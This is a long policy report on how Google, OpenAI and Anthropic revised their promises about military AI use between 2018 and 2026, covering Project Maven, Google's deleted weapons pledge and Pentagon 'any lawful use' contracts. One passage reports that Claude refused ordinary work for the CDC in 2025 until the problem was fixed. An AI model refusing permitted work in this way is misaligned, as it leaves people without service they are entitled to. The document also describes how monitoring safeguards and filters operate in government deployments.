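# How national-security framing has changed what AI companies promise, from 2018 onward

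## What AI companies promise, and what national-security framing means

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all build advanced artificial intelligence, and all four have published commitments about what they will and will not do with it. Since 2018 these commitments have covered much the same subjects, namely whether armed forces may use the technology, whether anyone may download it, which countries may buy it, and whether the company will deal with authoritarian governments. The commitments themselves have changed a good deal. Google, for example, promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025. Executives have increasingly explained such changes by pointing to a contest between democracies and their rivals, above all China. In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to give up two limits on the military use of its models, which was a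 harder test of a promise than any company had faced before.

### Four kinds of commitment

The word "promise" covers documents that bind companies to very different degrees. A company's AI principles are a public statement of values, often with a short list of uses it will not pursue. The company writes them alone and can change them at any time. Outsiders can compare the old and new wording using archived web pages, but they can rarely tell whether the company follows either version unless an employee or a journalist reveals a project. A company that breaks its principles loses some reputation and perhaps some staff, but it seldom loses anything in court.

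A usage policy binds the customer to rules about what the model may do. The company can change these rules too, and can write looser ones for a customer it wants. Whether it can detect a violation depends on where and how the model runs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) gives an unusually clear account of this, because the judge had to establish what Anthropic could see. On the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, safeguards monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals in 2025 because it was using that version, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, has a weaker safeguard that cannot block anything and only records risk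 scores, which Anthropic cannot read. The court called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model, so it might never find out if the Pentagon crossed a red line.

Contracts are legally binding, and in ordinary commerce neither side can change one alone. The government, however, can end a deal for its own convenience and order changes to the work, as Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). How far a company can restrict the government also depends on how the government buys, as Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). When an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the seller's standard terms,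 including its usage policy, are the starting point, so it is not unusual for a supplier to limit what the government does with its product. An agency can also use an "other transaction," a flexible agreement that is common for prototypes and falls outside the main federal purchasing rules. Its terms are whatever the two sides negotiate.

Remedies for a breach tend to come late. Under a standard federal contract, Tillipman explains, the supplier must usually keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. Under an "other transaction" agreement, even that procedure exists only if the parties wrote it in. The supplier may have a right to terminate, but by the time it does so, the use it objected to has already happened. When the model reaches soldiers inside another firm's product, as Claude did through Palantir's Maven Smart System, some of the relevant rights may sit in a private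 agreement between the two firms. The only check that can work in the moment is a technical one. A company that runs the model on its own cloud can filter requests, and OpenAI says it does this for the Pentagon. Outsiders don't know whether the filter or the contract would prevail if the filter blocked something the contract allowed.

These contracts are legally binding, unlike the published principles, but the public cannot easily read them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork from deals that the Pentagon signed with four AI companies in July 2025. Getting the pages took a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, and many were heavily redacted. The story ran fourteen months after the deals were signed.

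Frontier safety frameworks are the newest of the four. In a framework, a company sets out how it will test its strongest models for dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them, which can include halting development. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The company chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can revise both. Outside testers mostly need its agreement to take part. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, or face fines. But the company still largely decides what goes into its framework, so it can often change a commitment it finds inconvenient and stay within the law.

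### The contest between states as a reason

National-security framing means presenting AI mainly as a contest between states, so that people judge a company's choices by whether they help its own country or its allies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a clear example in his Washington Post opinion article *Who will control the future of AI?* (July 25, 2024). He wrote that either the United States and its allies would spread a global AI that shared its benefits widely, or authoritarian states would use AI to entrench and extend their power, and added, "There is no third option." He granted that the United States was ahead, called its continued lead "far from guaranteed", and cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

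Altman then asked for four things: strong security to protect the lead, far more data centres and power plants, a "commercial diplomacy policy" covering export controls and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). He complained to Axios that Washington was not showing "the level of seriousness that this warrants" (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024). His argument about democracy had become partly a request for infrastructure. Because OpenAI needed that infrastructure anyway, it is hard to test whether the argument was sincere, though the overlap does not show that it wasn't.

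Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion for more pessimistic reasons in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy by itself, since it helps propagandists and secret police as readily as anyone else, so he argued that democracies would have to secure the upper hand. His "current guess" at the best method was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer a share of the benefits (the carrot) to countries that supported it. In time, even its worst adversaries might find it better to take the bargain than to keep competing.

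Amodei hedged more than Altman did but was more explicit about force. None of Altman's four requests concerns weapons, while Amodei's plan depends partly on military superiority. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark called that strategy fundamentally flawed whatever one's ethics or geopolitics. He also called it contrary to US national security interests, a sign that the national-security vocabulary had spread even to a critic of the race.

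In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how people turn an issue into a security matter by speaking about it as one, a process they called securitization. Someone with standing declares that a threat endangers the survival of something the audience values, usually the state. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can justify measures that ordinary rules would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. They distinguished securitization from politicization, which only opens an issue to public argument.

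*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies securitization theory to commercial AI. It makes success depend on whether publics, legislatures or other stakeholders accept the threat and tolerate an extraordinary response, and it suggests that rivalry between the United States and China has made these audiences receptive. By this standard, a chief executive who writes that democracy depends on American AI has framed the issue but has not securitized it until others agree and act. Scholars often grouped as the Paris School have argued that security also spreads through routine paperwork and procedure, without dramatic speeches. A standard clause in a purchasing contract would fit that description. None of this settles whether the threat is real. China's ambitions may be as dangerous as Altman and Amodei say, and saying so may also benefit their companies.

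By 2025 the framing was common across the industry. When the federal government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan that year, Amazon replied that the country's economic and security interests were "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the companies' replies as evidence that they had thoroughly adopted the government's framing. Its broader objection is that equating AI leadership with national security turns a policy choice with several legitimate answers into a yes-or-no question about survival. That objection concerns regulation, but it also applies to companies' promises about their own conduct. A limit on military use that looks prudent as a guard against accident or abuse looks like a handicap once the worry is losing to China.

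### What Washington asked for, 2024 to 2026

US policy changed while the companies were making these arguments. On October 24, 2024, President Biden issued the first presidential memorandum on AI and national security. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) warned that a slow government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" and set three aims: lead the world in developing safe AI, use powerful AI for national security with safeguards, and build international rules. It assigned the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to test the strongest models before and after release, but only with the developers' consent. A White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), stressed that agencies must use AI "only in ways that align with democratic values".

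Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the memorandum the next day in its *Noteworthy* (2024). Paul Scharre observed that much of the memorandum was about the risk of falling behind, and welcomed its acknowledgment that AI could also cause harm by accident. Vivek Chilukuri thought the memorandum's fate would depend on whether the next administration adopted it.

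Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI the same day. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "dominance" in AI. On July 14, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The awards were other transactions, so their terms were negotiable, and the Pentagon did not guarantee that it would spend the full amount. According to Biddle, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon signed with Anthropic even though the company's usage policy already ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal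 autonomous warfare.

Six months later, the department wanted such limits removed. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend). He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he wanted them "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

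Such a term removes any limit the supplier has set beyond the law, and in practice it lets the government decide what the law permits. Tillipman thinks Hegseth's wording applies to models as well as contracts, so a model would fall short of it if its training or filters made it refuse a lawful military request. The memorandum also opposed "ideological" tuning of models. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported in October that the department had sent its buyers guidance on President Trump's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" directives.

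Civilian agencies came close to the same rule. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of their purchasing, first drafted a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". By June 2026 it had pulled back from that draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It has since issued final language, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

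Biden's officials and Hegseth both started from the premise that the United States must stay ahead of its rivals. Biden's officials concluded that the government needed safeguards of its own, while Hegseth concluded that suppliers' safeguards were an obstacle. People who share that premise can therefore still disagree about what to do about a company's limits.

### Reading a revision

When judging a revised promise, it helps to compare the exact wording before and after, since a ban on "weapons" and a ban on "harm" cover different things. It also helps to know what reason the company gave, who gave it and to whom, and what else changed in the same months, such as a new customer, a rival's product, a funding round, a staff revolt or a new president. What the company did next is usually the most telling evidence, because a company can easily tighten or loosen its wording but loses revenue if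 it turns down a large customer.

The timing of a change in a company's promises is not enough to show why the company made it. Google dropped its weapons pledge about two weeks after Trump's inauguration, but a new government, a new market and pressure from competitors can all arrive together, and a company may have drafted its change well before any of them. The company's stated reason is no more reliable, because a company that wants a contract can give the same explanation as one that fears China.

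The "any lawful use" demand was older than the public record first suggested. In March 2026, Tillipman traced the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon to Hegseth's January memorandum, a natural reading of what was then public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later dated the demand to the fall of 2025, when officials told Anthropic it must accept "all lawful uses" during talks about offering Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The memorandum turned a demand already under negotiation into a rule for everyone, so it cannot have started the dispute.

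Comparing companies is a better test of the framing's effect than comparing dates. Altman and Amodei made much the same case for democratic leadership within three months of each other in 2024. In February 2026 the Pentagon proposed much the same term to both their companies; OpenAI accepted an "all lawful purposes" standard and Anthropic refused. The framing alone can't explain that difference. Private documents from the time are even more helpful, because they show how people reasoned before they knew the outcome. The Anthropic lawsuit produced three months of emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official he was negotiating with, including draft contract language. Few of the other revisions have a comparable public record.

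## Google: from the 2018 weapons pledge to a classified Pentagon contract

Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons began as an answer to a staff protest over one military contract, Project Maven.

### Project Maven and the protest of 2018

The Pentagon created Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, because analysts had an enormous volume of footage to get through. The founding memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), ordered software that would detect and classify objects in the footage and alert analysts. The first use was in the campaign against Islamic State. The memorandum also gave a broader reason, the need to "maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". So the Pentagon was already presenting military AI as a contest between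 states a year before Google wrote its pledge.

Google joined as a subcontractor in 2017, but most of its staff did not learn about the project until 2018, when an employee wrote about it on the company's internal social network. Kowitt (2019) interviewed 32 current and former employees for *Inside Google's Civil War*, an account of what followed. Executives told worried staff that the work was defensive, and Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons.

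The protesting Google employees replied in *We work for Google* (2018), an open letter to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive. They argued that Greene had ruled out only a narrow set of uses, and that the military could easily use the software for those tasks once it had it. They wanted Google to cancel Maven at once, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". They also argued that Microsoft's and Amazon's participation did not make the contract any less risky for Google.

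The campaign lasted months and used Google's open culture. Organisers got a question about Maven into every weekly all-hands meeting, counted the people who quit over it and handed out stickers. Management held three town halls on AI ethics. When the protest became public in April, the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, according to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. It eventually gathered nearly 5,000.

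On June 1, 2018, Greene told her staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired in 2019. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) also described the decision as an attempt to head off a staff rebellion. Pichai later played down the role of staff pressure, telling a conference, "We don't run the company by referendum." He explained that he had listened to the people who build AI. Senior engineers had been among the first to object, so his explanation may not differ much from Greene's.

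Google also lost little money by giving way. The contract was worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, and Palantir took over the work. The protest therefore changed what Google did but didn't stop the Pentagon from getting the technology. Maven kept growing, and in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary set a deadline for making its current version a formal Pentagon programme, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

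### What the 2018 principles ruled out

Later in June, Pichai published seven AI principles on Google's blog and called them "concrete standards". Beneath them he listed four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would go ahead if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks";
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
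- tools for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
- anything whose purpose would breach widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The harm clause only required Google to weigh benefits against risks, while the other three were flat refusals. Pichai still promised less than the protesters had asked for. They wanted a ban on "warfare technology", which might have covered nearly everything an army buys, but he said Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue.

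The weapons clause may not have ruled out Maven. Injury is not the principal purpose of software that labels objects in video, and whether such software "directly" facilitates a strike is debatable. Google let the contract lapse without having to settle the question. Under the principles, Google's reviewers also had to consider whether the company was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one, a distinction that became much more important later. A later version, Google's *AI Principles*, stated that the list of refused applications "may evolve".

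Later in 2018, Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the principles may not have been the only reason it withdrew.

### DeepMind's terms and the Nimbus contract

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 and that now builds its Gemini models, had an older and much broader promise. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis has said the acquisition agreement specified that none of its technology would go to "military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in June 2026, quotes him in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Such a restriction would have excluded even the cybersecurity and training work that Google's 2018 principles allowed. In 2018 DeepMind,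 Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

The public has never seen the 2014 agreement, and it's unclear who could have enforced it once Google owned DeepMind. An independent ethics board was reportedly another condition of the sale. In a chronology reproduced in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch says the board met once, informally, in 2015 and then effectively lapsed. Hassabis later tried to win DeepMind a more independent legal structure, but Pichai refused. Hassabis then decided it was more useful to build trust and stay involved, so that he could help decide safety questions as they came up.

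The 2018 principles were tested in 2021, when Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government worth about $1.2 billion. That October, more than 500 workers at the two companies protested in an open letter that the contract would allow further surveillance of Palestinians. The Intercept later found training materials indicating that Nimbus would include facial detection, object tracking and sentiment analysis, according to Novara Media's *Google's Internal Rebellion Over Israel Goes Global*.

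Google defended the contract as ordinary government work on its commercial cloud. A spokesperson told TIME in 2024 that the contract was "not directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. Customers also had to follow Google's acceptable use policy, which forbids violating other people's legal rights. *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* quotes the policy as also forbidding "violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury".

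The Intercept's evidence shows what Israel could buy but not how Israeli agencies used it, so it can't prove that Google broke its pledge. But Nimbus does expose a weakness in the pledge's wording, which defined forbidden technologies mostly by their purpose. A general cloud service has no particular purpose until a customer chooses one, so whether Google was keeping its promise on surveillance depended on uses that outsiders and most of its own staff could not see.

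By 2024 Google was treating protest very differently. In April it fired workers after sit-ins over Nimbus, and said that everyone it dismissed had been "directly involved in disruptive activity". Some of those workers wrote in The Nation (2024) that Google had not even given an accurate count of the firings. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* reported that in May about 200 DeepMind employees, 5 percent of the laboratory, signed a letter calling on Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. They argued that such contracts went against Google's AI principles, which still contained the weapons clause that Google removed nine months later.

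### What Google deleted in February 2025

Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced new AI principles on February 4, 2025, in a Google post titled *Responsible AI*. The new principles no longer included the section on applications that Google would not pursue.

| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy AI whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | No mention |
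| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy AI for surveillance that violates international norms | No mention |
| International law and human rights | Google will not design or deploy AI whose purpose contravenes them | Google will use oversight and due diligence "to align with" them, as well as with user goals and social responsibility |
| Overall benefit and harm | Google goes ahead if it believes benefits substantially outweigh risks | Essentially the same test |

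Google kept its commitment to weigh benefits against risks but dropped its flat refusals. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That seems a fair description of the sentence in Google's *Our AI Principles*, which lists international law as one of several things to align with. The announcement was a little firmer, saying that Google's work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights. It named no application that Google would refuse on those grounds, though it said that product policies and terms of use still contained prohibitions, such as one on illegal use.

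Hassabis and Manyika gave three reasons for the update. The first was that billions of people used AI and it was becoming a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones. This reason has some merit, since a rule about principal purposes is awkward to apply to a language model, which has none. But that is a reason to rewrite the rule in terms of what customers do. Google could have kept its refusal to build weapons while selling general models, and in 2018 it had already told its reviewers to treat general and custom tools differently.

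Hassabis developed the point in an interview, Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that many Chinese, Western and open models were now available and called much of the technology "commoditized", but also said that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited". These claims are in tension. If armed forces can get a comparable model from anyone, Google's refusal does little harm to national defence, and Google would be uniquely useful mainly in work few others could do.

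Hassabis and Manyika's next reason was that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had all published frameworks for developing AI safely. Google (2025) gave the same explanation in its annual report on responsible AI. Common standards might well justify replacing a company's own principles on testing or documentation, but they don't explain why Google removed its limits on weapons and surveillance, because neither man cited a standard that replaced those limits. Even the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, excludes military uses.

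Hassabis and Manyika's remaining reason was geopolitical. They described a "global competition" for AI leadership, argued that democracies should lead, and said that companies and governments with democratic values should together build AI that "supports national security". This is the only one of their reasons that could justify taking on work Google had previously refused, because it makes a company's limits look like a disadvantage for its own side.

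Even so, the argument doesn't fully justify deleting the clause. When Axios asked Hassabis about the change, he gave defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks as examples of how Google could help. The 2018 principles already allowed cybersecurity work and did not prohibit biological defence. Hassabis also said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but added that some countries were building them. Neither he nor Manyika named a project that the old clause had blocked and that a democracy needed. Such projects are easy to imagine, such as software that helps soldiers pick targets more accurately, but Google would have had to defend them openly.

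The removal of the surveillance clause is even harder to explain. The clause allowed Google to help intelligence agencies as long as it didn't help with surveillance that broke accepted norms. A company that wants democracies to lead because they respect human rights would seem to have good reason to keep that limit.

Turner makes a related objection in a longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Even if the United States would lose to authoritarian rivals without military AI, he writes, Google could still sell AI for the uses it thought justified and rule out the rest by contract. Hassabis's answer, in effect, is that the right people and committees can weigh each case. Judging case by case avoids some of the rigidity of a fixed list, but employees and the public can no longer say in advance what Google would turn down.

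Critics attributed the change to politics. *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP report in Fortune, noted that Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. A Google spokesperson answered AFP's questions by pointing to the post. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), from the Washington privacy group EPIC, urged the company to put preventing harm ahead of profit. But Google had been returning to defence work well before Trump returned to office. In December 2022, under President Biden, it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, so it had a commercial motive at least two years before the geopolitical one appeared in its principles.

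### The classified contract of April 2026

Google's military business grew quickly after the deletion. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI deals to Google and three other companies, and in December GenAI.mil launched with Google's Gemini chatbot. By March 2026 Google was supplying AI agents for unclassified work to a Pentagon workforce of three million. The next step was classified networks, where the military plans missions, analyses intelligence and chooses targets. The Pentagon wanted "any lawful use" terms there, which Anthropic had just refused.

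Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday, April 27, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company confirmed that it had amended its existing Pentagon contract to provide access to its models through an API, which lets the Pentagon's software send requests to them. In a statement in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, Google called providing access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" a responsible way to support national security.

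Google has not published the contract's terms. Public knowledge of them comes mainly from a report by The Information, which relied on a single anonymous source, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Reuters could not verify that report at first, but a source confirmed the central term, "all lawful use", to Axios for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

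By these accounts, the Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", but under the contract it "should not" use the model to watch Americans en masse or to run autonomous weapons unless people keep "appropriate" oversight and control. Lawyers read "should not" as an expectation, since a binding ban would normally say "shall not". As far as outsiders know, the contract doesn't define "appropriate". It is also unclear whether the phrase about human oversight applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, the contract might allow domestic mass surveillance under human oversight.

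Another clause, quoted by Reuters in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, gives Google no "right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. The agreement also requires Google to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, as Tom's Hardware also reported in *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

The duty to adjust filters may be the most important term in the contract. Google probably can't see what the Pentagon asks Gemini to do on a classified network cut off from the internet. The filters were the only limit that didn't depend on the Pentagon's restraint, and Google gave up that limit when it agreed to change them on request.

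In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, also read Google's contract as letting the government do anything lawful and requiring Google to remove safeguards that get in the way. Lawful uses are broad, since American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it. Bullock thought OpenAI's Pentagon contract gave at least some guarantee against domestic mass surveillance that Google's lacked. He cautioned that OpenAI had released only part of its contract and that the rest might undercut the guarantee.

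Google says it remains committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Kirsch called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

Read narrowly, the 2018 principles might not have prevented the contract, since Gemini is not a weapon and Google was selling the Pentagon a general product. But Google had promised not to "deploy" AI for weapons or abusive surveillance, and it could hardly keep that promise after giving up any say over how the customer used the model. The promise was no longer in force in 2026, so Google did not have to explain how the contract fit with it.

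### Why the protest failed

More than 580 employees signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse all classified work, arguing that this was the only way Google could be sure of avoiding involvement in the harms they feared. The signers included over 20 directors and vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers. Google signed the contract anyway, at almost the same time the letter became public. The letter later had around 1,000 signatures, and the company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

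The number of signatures is part of the explanation. Nearly 5,000 people signed in 2018, when Google was a smaller company, but many employees in 2026 didn't know there was anything to sign. Google never announced the deal internally, and Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a group on the messaging app Signal. Maven was also secret at first, but protesters had months to campaign against a contract with an expiry date. The 2026 letter came too late for a long campaign before Google signed the deal.

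Google had also made organising harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, says the company learned from that episode to crack down on internal communication, and that it shut many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. She also thinks layoffs have weakened tech workers, particularly now that their employers hope AI can replace some of them. The firings of 2024 probably made organising harder too. A third of the 2026 letter's signatories asked to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation.

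Turner had expected a mass petition to fail. He thought AI companies depend on a few people they can't easily replace, and that one of them threatening to leave would matter more than a hundred ordinary engineers doing so. So he turned to Dean, who had already spoken out against using AI for mass surveillance. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to fight for them, and Dean joined a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that included contract language and a review body. Google's leaders could override the body's advice, but the company's AI staff would be informed of any overrides in a yearly report. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, who, Turner says, never gave him an answer.

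This is one participant's account, and some of it is guesswork. Turner thinks a threat by Dean to resign would have produced at least one binding term, so he infers that Dean never made one, but he can't know that. Dean left Google in August 2026, and nothing public ties his departure to the contract. Turner's description of the atmosphere inside the company is more persuasive. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal, which gave people a reason to wait.

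The biggest difference, though, was probably in the consequences of refusing. In 2018, dropping Maven meant losing a small contract. By April 2026, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for keeping two limits. Google also had a large government business and was fighting antitrust cases. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, so Google could say that its position was normal. The 2018 protesters had rejected the argument that everyone else was doing it, but at that time nobody had punished a company for refusing as a warning to others.

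The earlier victory may have worked against the later protest. In March 2026 The New York Times reported, in a passage Turner reproduces, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had walked away in 2018. They feared it might do so again, and the court brief that Dean signed added to their concern. Turner takes the officials' reluctance as a sign that employees had slowed the deal. That reluctance also gave Google a reason to prove that its staff no longer decided such things.

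Some employees left, including René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who resigned over the contract in a letter described in TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. In London, DeepMind staff began a union drive in May. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) traces the drive to the 2025 deletion of the weapons pledge. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service, and by August the two sides disagreed about which staff the union should cover. Through a recognised union, staff could at least keep pressing Google after a contract was signed, which they can rarely do with an open letter.

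### The drone-swarm withdrawal

On February 11, 2026, however, Google told the government that it was leaving a $100 million Pentagon prize contest after advancing in it. The contest sought software that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice, turning a spoken word such as "left" into instructions for the aircraft. Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", but records that Bloomberg reviewed showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Bloomberg described the records the day after Google signed the classified contract.

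A year after deleting the weapons clause, Google still had a process that could stop a military project. Even Turner, who had good reason to be scornful, accepts that the review sometimes constrains Google. The decision also fits Hassabis and Manyika's 2025 statement that Google would consider whether work needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on widely available technology. Voice control for drone swarms is bespoke military engineering, unlike access to Gemini, which is a general product. Google appears to have replaced its ban on weapons with a more limited practice of declining to build some of them itself.

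That practice matters morally, since designing a weapon involves a company more closely than selling a tool that might end up in one. But it does more to keep Google's engineers from building weapons than to protect anyone from what the Pentagon does with Gemini. Reviewers can weigh the benefits and risks of a drone contest because its purpose is written into the rules, but they can't do that for classified requests that Google never sees.

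The withdrawal was also an easier test than the contract. Google was not sure to earn any of the $100 million, which was the prize money for the whole contest, and any company could leave without penalty. Google also gave the government a reason unrelated to ethics. This avoided a public argument with the Pentagon, but it left employees with no stated limit to hold Google to when the classified contract came up two months later.

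## OpenAI: from a ban on military use to a Pentagon agreement

OpenAI's first rule on military use was broader than Google's 2018 principles, which allowed work with armed forces that did not involve weapons. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy appeared to rule out military use altogether. OpenAI has since revised its position several times, and the reasons it gave have also changed. By July 2026, it was willing to support offensive military operations under certain conditions.

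### The rewrite of January 2024

OpenAI's old policy prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. The ban on "military and warfare" was much broader than the ban on weapons development, since it would seem to cover even an army's translation, payroll and logistics. On January 10, 2024, OpenAI replaced this wording with a rule against using its service "to harm yourself or others". The new rule still listed developing or using weapons as an example of harm but no longer mentioned the military.

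OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) describes that day's changes only as making the policy clearer and adding guidance for particular services. Niko Felix, a company spokesperson, told The Intercept for *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* that OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, because ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. He would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use, but he said the policy banned any use of the technology, "including by the military", to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property.

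In a later email, Felix gave another reason for the change: OpenAI wanted to take on some national-security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the new policy was meant to allow "the ability to have these discussions". This is more convincing than the appeal to clarity, since "military and warfare" was already clear. Even a purely defensive DARPA project is hard to reconcile with a ban on military use, but OpenAI could have made an exception for cybersecurity and kept the rest of the ban. Deleting the phrase allowed any military work that did not count as harm or weapons.

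Felix did not mention China or the need for democracies to lead. Altman made that case in an article six months later, so OpenAI removed its broadest military restriction before publicly offering the national-security argument for doing so.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the new policy put legality ahead of safety. She pointed out that developing weapons and waging war are often lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, expected the narrower wording to let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not work on weapons themselves. She called that distinction disingenuous, because a weapon depends on the command systems around it.

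The old ban may also have been weaker in practice than it looked. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. Some US military staff already seemed to be using ChatGPT-based tools for paperwork, and Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, was reselling OpenAI's software.

### From office work to drone defence

OpenAI turned to a geopolitical argument on October 24, 2024, the day of President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. In a statement on its own approach, OpenAI (2024) argued that democracies should keep the lead in AI and that the technology could help them "deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict". The possible uses it listed were fairly mild: scientific research, logistics, translation, summarising documents, and studying how to reduce civilian harm. It repeated its ban on using its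 technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

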